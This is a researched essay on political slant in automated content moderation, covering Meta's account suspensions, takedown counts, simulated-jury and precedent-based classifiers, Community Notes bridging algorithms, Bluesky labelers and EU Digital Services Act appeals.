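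Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement opposed to President Trump, for about 90 minutes on 17 October, at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its security systems had detected a tool built on Anthropic's Claude model reading profiles and posts. Meta also blamed its systems for taking down the page of a Senate candidate in Florida.

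Both explanations for the No Kings suspension concern suspicious activity, not harmful speech. If either is true, the case shows the danger of letting software suspend political accounts during a campaign, but it isn't evidence of how a language model defines harm. The mistranslation in Brazil didn't involve a moderation decision. The best-known cases are too few, and their causes too uncertain, to establish a slant to the right. They do suggest one, because opponents of Trump and supporters of Lula are on the left and the complaints from Bolsonaro's side received less attention.

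### Counting takedowns

Repro Uncensored, which tracks online censorship of groups concerned with gender, health and justice, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026. At that pace, the 2026 total would be more than six times the 2025 total. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre gives a figure of 81 for 2024 and describes the 2025 cases as removals and "severe restrictions", a broader category than takedowns. Meta denied that there was an escalating trend of censorship.

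Calculating a takedown rate requires the number of accounts that could have been taken down. Suppose Meta wrongly disables one account in a thousand every six months, and a monitoring group hears about every case among the 105,000 accounts it can reach. The group will record 105 cases. If publicity extends its reach to 657,000 accounts, it will record 657 cases, although the risk to each account has not changed. Nobody has published how many accounts Repro Uncensored could have heard about in either period.

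The takedowns also have mixed causes. In CIVICUS LENS's *Fundamental rights are not optional for technology companies* (2026), the group's director, Martha Dimitratou, describes people filing repeated copyright complaints to get accounts disabled. One of them admitted to being paid to do it. In Turkey, the group documented blocks and restrictions on more than 150 LGBTQ accounts around Pride. Language models may have played no part in these cases, and the large wave of takedowns began in October 2025, months before the March announcement.

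The count also can't show a political slant, because Repro Uncensored doesn't follow a comparable set of conservative groups. A count from Brazil has the same limits. *A Meta está barrando conteúdos políticos nas eleições, mas deixando robôs agirem* (Melo, 2026) reports that CTRL+Z tallied over a thousand restrictions and bans in October.

Individual cases can still reveal a fault. Dimitratou says that Meta classified many of the affected accounts, which include queer organisations and reproductive health providers, under policies on sexual solicitation, prescription drugs or account integrity. Sexual solicitation is one of the areas in which Meta reports its largest gains in accuracy. The models could make fewer mistakes overall while a larger share of those mistakes affects people who discuss sex for medical or political reasons.

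The cases also raise doubts about appeals. In *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, Ströbele Romero (2026) describes a Berlin journalist, Fran Soza Martínez, who lost the Instagram accounts of two queer projects after Meta disabled the Facebook account linked to them. When he followed the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, though he hadn't submitted any. Meta had promised in March that people would make the final decision, but it didn't answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether a person is guaranteed to review such appeals.

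### The Oversight Board's co-chairs

The four co-chairs of the Oversight Board responded within days of the March announcement in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues saw large potential benefits if the models performed as Meta hoped, including fewer wrongful removals, clearer explanations for users, better moderation in languages that Meta had served poorly, and the ability to find violations on a scale that people can't match. Reviewers would also see less of the worst material. That benefit requires only that the models be good enough to use, even if they are no more accurate than people.

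The co-chairs also warned that models struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, may carry biases, and may not adapt quickly enough in a crisis. They were uneasy about models deciding what people may say without human rights at the core of those decisions. They called for independent oversight whether people or machines moderate content, and offered the Board's services. The Board would gain work and influence from this, but its argument for independent oversight applies whoever provides it.

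They asked Meta to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and in conflict zones. Since then, Meta's main accuracy figures have been worldwide averages. Within about three months of announcing the rollout, Meta had language models handling about half the cases that people used to review, but it has published too little to show whether the models' decisions have a political slant.

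## Remedies and how well they work

A platform can try to reduce slant in its moderation by writing a more detailed policy and sending uncertain cases to human reviewers. But the policy still contains its writers' definition of harm, and the reviewers bring their own. Other remedies change who sets the definition, or let users and outsiders challenge it.

### Simulated juries

When annotators disagree, developers normally train a classifier on the majority's label, which discards the minority's view. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) kept every annotator's view and let the operator decide whose should count.

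Researchers used a collection of 107,620 social media comments. Five people had rated each comment's toxicity from 0 to 4, and the collection recorded the race, gender, politics and other traits of its 17,280 annotators. The researchers combined a language model, which reads the comment, with the kind of system that predicts which films a customer will like. The combined model learns the rating habits of each annotator and of the groups they belong to, and predicts how every annotator would rate a new comment.

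The operator then specifies the makeup of a twelve-seat jury, for example six conservatives and six liberals. The software fills the seats with matching annotators chosen at random, averages their predicted ratings, and repeats this with 100 different juries. The median of these averages is the verdict, and a rating of 1 ("slightly toxic") or more counts as toxic.

Suppose conservatives give the post "Conservatives are poisoning our schools. None of them should be allowed to teach" an average rating of 1.4 and progressives give it 0.6, and the ratings are reversed when the post is about progressives. A jury of six conservatives and six progressives averages 1.0 for both posts, so the system flags both. Replacing one conservative with a progressive skews the definition of harm, because the attack on conservatives then averages 0.93 and stays up, while the attack on progressives averages 1.07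 and gets flagged.

The predictions were fairly good, missing individual annotators' ratings by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier. For Black annotators, whose ratings the ordinary classifier predicted least accurately, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version given only the annotators' groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from information about individuals. The label "conservative" on a seat therefore only loosely predicts how its occupant will vote.

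Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. On average, these reversed 13.6% of the ordinary classifier's verdicts. Two annotators disagreed 46% of the time on the comments whose verdicts were reversed, compared with 37% on the rest. The share of non-white members on the juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, but the shares of liberals and conservatives were about the same in both. Ten moderators gave priority to the groups that the sample comments attacked. Waldron's account of harm supports that choice, because members of an attacked group know best what the attack does to their standing. A critic could object that this lets complainants help judge their own complaints.

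The method's main weakness is that the operator chooses the jury. Gordon and colleagues concede that an operator could leave out a relevant group or seat racists, and that a platform could use the jury to avoid blame for its own decisions. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that the people affected can contest it, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side strikes a juror. Their software can also find the smallest change of seats that would reverse a verdict, which would reveal the one-seat difference in the schools example. Publishing the twelve seats would improve on an annotator pool that nobody outside the company can inspect. It wouldn't correct a slanted policy, however, and the method's annotators rated toxicity without applying any platform's rules.

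### Deciding by precedent

In *Case as Judge*, researchers at Xiaohongshu, the Chinese social media company behind RedNote, tried to stop the language model from making any of the verdicts (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026). Their system judges each post by comparing it with past decisions.

A model first turns the post, including any images, video or sound, into a short structured description. It copies out the six to eight most suspicious phrases and adds the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. A second model converts this description into a list of numbers, which software uses to find the 16 most similar posts in a library of 40,000 decided cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and its label counts only if the new post meets that threshold. The new post gets the most common label among those that count. If no case is similar enough, a person decides.

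The company changes the policy by relabeling the affected cases. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 RedNote posts that expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk for stirring up hostility between men and women. A revised policy with new exemptions then changed the correct label for a fifth of the posts. After the change, the system's average precision across the four levels fell from 84.6% to 82.9%, and its average recall fell from 83.9% to 82.8%. A language model trained on the posts fell further, from 77.2% to 65.1% in precision and from 76.6% to 65.6% in recall.

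The comparison after the change favours the case library, because it had the new labels while at least one rival was still using examples with the old ones. The result shows that relabelling cases works, but not that it works better than giving the same new labels to another system. Relabelling also takes a lot of labour. If the changed labels were spread evenly, someone had to relabel about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases.

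Precedents make verdicts more consistent and easier to trace. When Lu and colleagues had a general model, GPT-6.1 Sol, write the descriptions five times, the five most similar cases changed for 11.6% of the safe posts. With their own specially trained model, the cases never changed. A user who appeals could in principle see which past decisions led to the post's removal, which is better evidence than a language model's explanation of itself. The method may also avoid a problem that Majumdar and colleagues found on Bluesky, where showing language models the most similar past posts doubled their false alarms. The Xiaohongshu system doesn't use a language model to interpret the examples, and it sets each case's threshold to limit false alarms. Nobody has tested the two approaches on the same posts.

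The slant can still enter through the labels. Suppose a post demands deportation, and eleven labelled cases are similar enough to count towards the decision. If six are labelled as attacks and five as political opinion, the system removes the post. If a manager relabels one of the six attacks as political opinion, the post stays up, and so may many later ones like it. That edit is harder for outsiders to notice than a change to the written policy. The first model can also add its own slant, because it determines which phrases count as suspicious. Lu and colleagues' main results don't separate posts that attack men from posts that attack women, so they can't show whether the system treats the two alike.

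### Notes that need agreement across camps

X's Community Notes does not use a hand-picked panel. It addresses a different concern about slant, the suspicion that whoever decides what is false belongs to one political side.

Contributors write notes, and other contributors rate them as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). When Twitter, as X was then called, launched the system in 2021, it showed a note if at least 84% of raters found it helpful, which allowed a large camp to push its own notes through. In February 2022 it switched to a formula that rewards agreement between people who usually disagree, a method called bridging. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, a paper by Twitter staff, give the formula for predicting how user u will rate note n:

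predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how much more generous this rater is than others. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The intercept i_n is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoint. Twitter showed a note if its intercept was at least 0.40.

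The method is called matrix factorisation because it approximates a huge, mostly empty table of raters and notes using a few numbers for each row and column. No one tells the software who is on the left or the right. It chooses the numbers that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy, the software attributes a rating to viewpoint whenever possible.

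The invented example below has ten raters for each note, all equally generous, with viewpoints of −1 (left) or +1 (right). The general tendency μ is 0.2.

| Note | Left raters who found it helpful | Right raters who found it helpful | Share helpful | Viewpoint f_n | Intercept i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.59 | Yes |
| B | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | −0.51 | 0.29 | No |
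| C | 10 of 10 | None rated it | 100% | −0.67 | 0.13 | No |

The old rule would have shown notes B and C but not A. Note C's ratings are 0.8 above the general tendency, but only raters on the left rated it, so either real helpfulness or shared viewpoint could explain the difference. Because the software penalizes intercepts more heavily, it attributes five sixths of the 0.8 to viewpoint and the remaining 0.13 to helpfulness.

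Twitter's own tests were encouraging. In a survey, people who saw notes that the formula scored highly were 26% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. In an earlier survey, Republicans found the notes chosen by the formula about ten percentage points more helpful than those chosen by simpler methods, and Democrats about three points more. On Twitter itself, users who saw a note on a post were 25–34% less likely to like or repost it.

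Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared contributors' behaviour in the months before and after Twitter switched to a new rule for judging notes. A score for how cleanly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.74 to 0.65, but the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators rated the later notes higher, but the difference was small enough to be chance. The new rule also reached a verdict on fewer notes. Twitter was changing in other ways at the time, so the switch may not have caused all of these effects.

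Bridging, which requires agreement between camps, doesn't result in both sides being corrected equally often. In Renault and colleagues' data, most of the notes that met this requirement were on posts by Republicans.

### What the bridging rule misses

In September 2022 Twitter began scoring contributors by how often their ratings matched a note's final status, and required new contributors to reach a minimum score before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encouraged people to guess the winning side. The share of raters in the smaller camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how closely a note's viewpoint matched their own fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

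Notes on controversial subjects, such as national politics and public health, also fell behind other notes, though they became more likely to appear. The share that reached "helpful" status rose from 6.1% to 12.6%, compared with a rise from 6.2% to 19.9% for other subjects. Twitter had relaxed its definition of "helpful" at about the same time, which probably explains why both shares rose. Alimohammadi and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because it doesn't identify the cause.

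Bertani and colleagues interpret weaker partisan patterns as a sign that bridging was working, but Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret similar patterns a few months later as a sign of conformity. It is hard to tell from ratings alone whether a contributor has become fairer or has learned what the system rewards. The smaller camp rated controversial notes less often, with a drop of about 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. This fits conformity better, since a fairer rater would have no reason to avoid those notes.

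Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable from their own past viewpoint and generosity, whether or not they agree with the majority. This would remove the reward for guessing the outcome. The method also reduced the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7%, though better predictions don't guarantee more accurate notes.

A deeper limitation is that the formula places everyone on a single line. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, refitted it to 212.9 million ratings from the public data up to June 2026 and found a second kind of disagreement, which they interpret as being about trust in institutions. Suppose two conservatives, one who trusts the public health agencies and one who doesn't, both find a note about vaccines helpful. They agree despite that difference, but the formula places them at almost the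 same point, so it gives the note little credit.

X showed about 11% of all the notes Andreou and Sirivianos studied. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, it showed 71.5% of those that were neutral on the second scale and 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. Some of the notes X didn't show may have been less helpful, and Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should have shown them. But a system that considers only disagreement between left and right will miss notes that people on both sides of a different disagreement find helpful.

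A platform could apply the same formula to the votes of the annotators who label a harm classifier's training data. It would then train the classifier only on the harm that remains after the effect of annotators' viewpoints is removed. That should reduce partisan slant in the labels, but an insult that only one camp recognises as harmful would no longer count as harm. If both large camps look down on the same small minority, attacks on that minority would easily get past the classifier.

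### Meta's plan to take notes abroad

Meta built its own notes system from X's published code. In January 2025 it announced the system and said it would end its professional fact-checking programme in the United States. It later asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out of an expansion. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published on 26 March 2026, neither endorses nor opposes the plan.

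The Board recommended keeping notes out of countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and at first out of those with a history of large disinformation networks. It wanted repressive countries left out until Meta could show that it protects contributors' privacy. Its concern about divided societies matches the problem of sorting contributors along a single line. An expert told the Board that a country might be split between liberals and conservatives while its contributors rate notes according to how they feel about a football star. The software would then look for agreement between the star's fans and critics instead of between liberals and conservatives. The Board warned that in conflicts over religion, caste or language, a misleading note about a minority could win approval from every group the software identifies.

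The Board also doubted that notes could be the main answer to misinformation. It cited a study of X in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed that note to users. Another study found that notes took an average of 26 hours to appear, by which time most of a post's eventual viewers have already seen it. On Meta's platforms, a post with a note is not penalized and keeps its reach. Supporters can reasonably count this as a strength, because a mistaken note does much less damage to its target than a mistaken removal.

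Meta has greatly expanded its American Community Notes programme. It published about 900 notes in the first six months (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). By September 2026, Meta counted more than 50,000 notes and 1.4 million contributors (Mündges, 2026, *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*). Meta says it now labels twice as many posts a day as its American fact-checkers did.

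Community Notes often don't appear on the posts that fact-checkers have checked. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at Instagram posts that the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025 and found notes on only 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York. Contributors choose what to correct, and divisive claims are both harder to agree on and more likely to matter in an election. A notes system can therefore be politically balanced and still leave the most disputed falsehoods uncorrected.

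In June 2026 Meta said in its *Community Notes PAO* that it was carrying out the Oversight Board's main recommendation "in part", and promised to update the Board on its criteria for choosing countries. In September it announced Community Notes tests in 16 Latin American countries. In its *Statement on Meta's Community Notes testing in 16 Latin American countries* (2026), the Board complained that it had not received the first report on those criteria, and said that some of the countries certainly had the risk factors it had warned about.

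### Letting users choose

Bluesky tries to avoid a single definition of harm. Since March 2024 it has let anyone run a labelling service, and users subscribe to the ones they trust. A service attaches labels such as "rude" or "AI-generated image" to posts or accounts, and each subscriber decides whether a label should hide the post, put a warning on it or do nothing. Blacksky, a community of Black users, runs one well-known service. Bluesky itself still removes illegal material and serious abuse. Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford had proposed a similar arrangement, called "middleware", in 2020, mainly to reduce platform owners' power over political speech.

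Optional filters suit offence best, because they make it easy to avoid, and Feinberg thought the case for restricting offence was weaker when people could easily avoid it. A conservative teacher could subscribe to a service that hides posts like "Conservatives are poisoning our schools", and a progressive neighbour could leave the filter off. Neither has to accept the other's idea of rudeness, and everyone who hasn't filtered the post can still see it.

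Filtering one's own feed doesn't prevent many harms, because other people still see the content. If someone posts a woman's home address and urges readers to visit her, hiding the post from herself doesn't protect her from those readers. A parent can filter out false claims about measles vaccines and still have a baby who catches measles from a family that believed them. On Waldron's account, hate speech damages a group's standing with everyone else, and hiding the attack from the group doesn't repair that. A platform therefore needs one common rule for threats, incitement and private information, and anyone who accepts the broad view of harm will want that rule to cover more.

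The common layer also matters because many users will never change the default settings. Bluesky's own system missed most of the violations in Majumdar and colleagues' random sample, so users who want stricter moderation depend heavily on the optional services. Many of these services rely on volunteers, who can burn out, hold grudges or use a biased classifier. Having a choice of services makes it easier for users to leave a slanted one, but it doesn't make that service less slanted.

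### Reasons, appeals and outside audits

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves the definition of harm largely with the platform but gives users ways to contest its decisions. A platform that removes or demotes a post must tell its author which rule it applied, what facts it relied on and whether it used automated tools. The author then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform rejects their report and leaves the post up. The smallest companies are exempt from the complaints procedure.

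The Act also bars platforms from deciding these complaints by automated means alone. Meta is handing more of its review to language models, and this rule gives European users a legal right to some human involvement, which Meta has not clearly promised. But a platform might technically comply by having a person approve a model's recommendation in a few seconds.

Users who lose an appeal to the platform can go to a certified independent body at little or no cost, but its decision doesn't bind the platform. The reversal rate is 30% at the platforms and 52% at the dispute bodies, so both stages seem to correct many mistakes, although the second figure may include wins by default.

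Appeals can correct a mistake from any source, whether a bad label, a low threshold or a model's political leaning, but only one post at a time and only for users who complain. They are also slow. Dispute bodies have up to 90 days to decide, or 180 in complex cases, so a campaign post removed in the last week before an election may not be restored until long after the vote. If the rule itself is slanted, a reviewer who applies it correctly will uphold the removal. And if a platform has a language model write the statement of reasons, the user may contest an explanation that had little to do with the decision.

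Outside audits can find patterns that individual appeals miss. The Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors check whether the company has met its legal duties, but none of those duties requires similar error rates for different political camps. Since October 2025, approved researchers have also been able to request internal data to study systemic risks. This could give them the posts themselves, including those the platform left up, which public databases lack.

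In reviewing Meta's conduct in the 2021 Gaza war, BSR's consultants used their access to internal data to trace unequal treatment to specific faults. But Meta had commissioned the review and was free to drop recommendations, including one that would have helped outsiders check for unequal treatment themselves.

Civil liberties groups have asked for much of this since 2018, when EFF and others published the Santa Clara Principles. The principles call on companies to publish how many posts they remove, notify the affected users and offer a real appeal. A 2021 revision also calls on them to disclose how they use automation and when governments are involved in their decisions. Disclosing government involvement addresses a source of slant that the technical remedies cannot correct, since a jury, a case library or a neutral model will all enforce a rule that an official asked for.

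With policy-as-prompt, a platform could also publish the prompt that defines harm and name the model that applies it, so that anyone could run matched posts through them. People who want to evade the rules would study the prompt too. This is a serious objection for spam and fraud, where people profit from evasion, but a weaker one for political speech, where users need to know what they may say. A platform that still fears evasion could give independent auditors the prompt, the model, and a record of every edit and who requested it.
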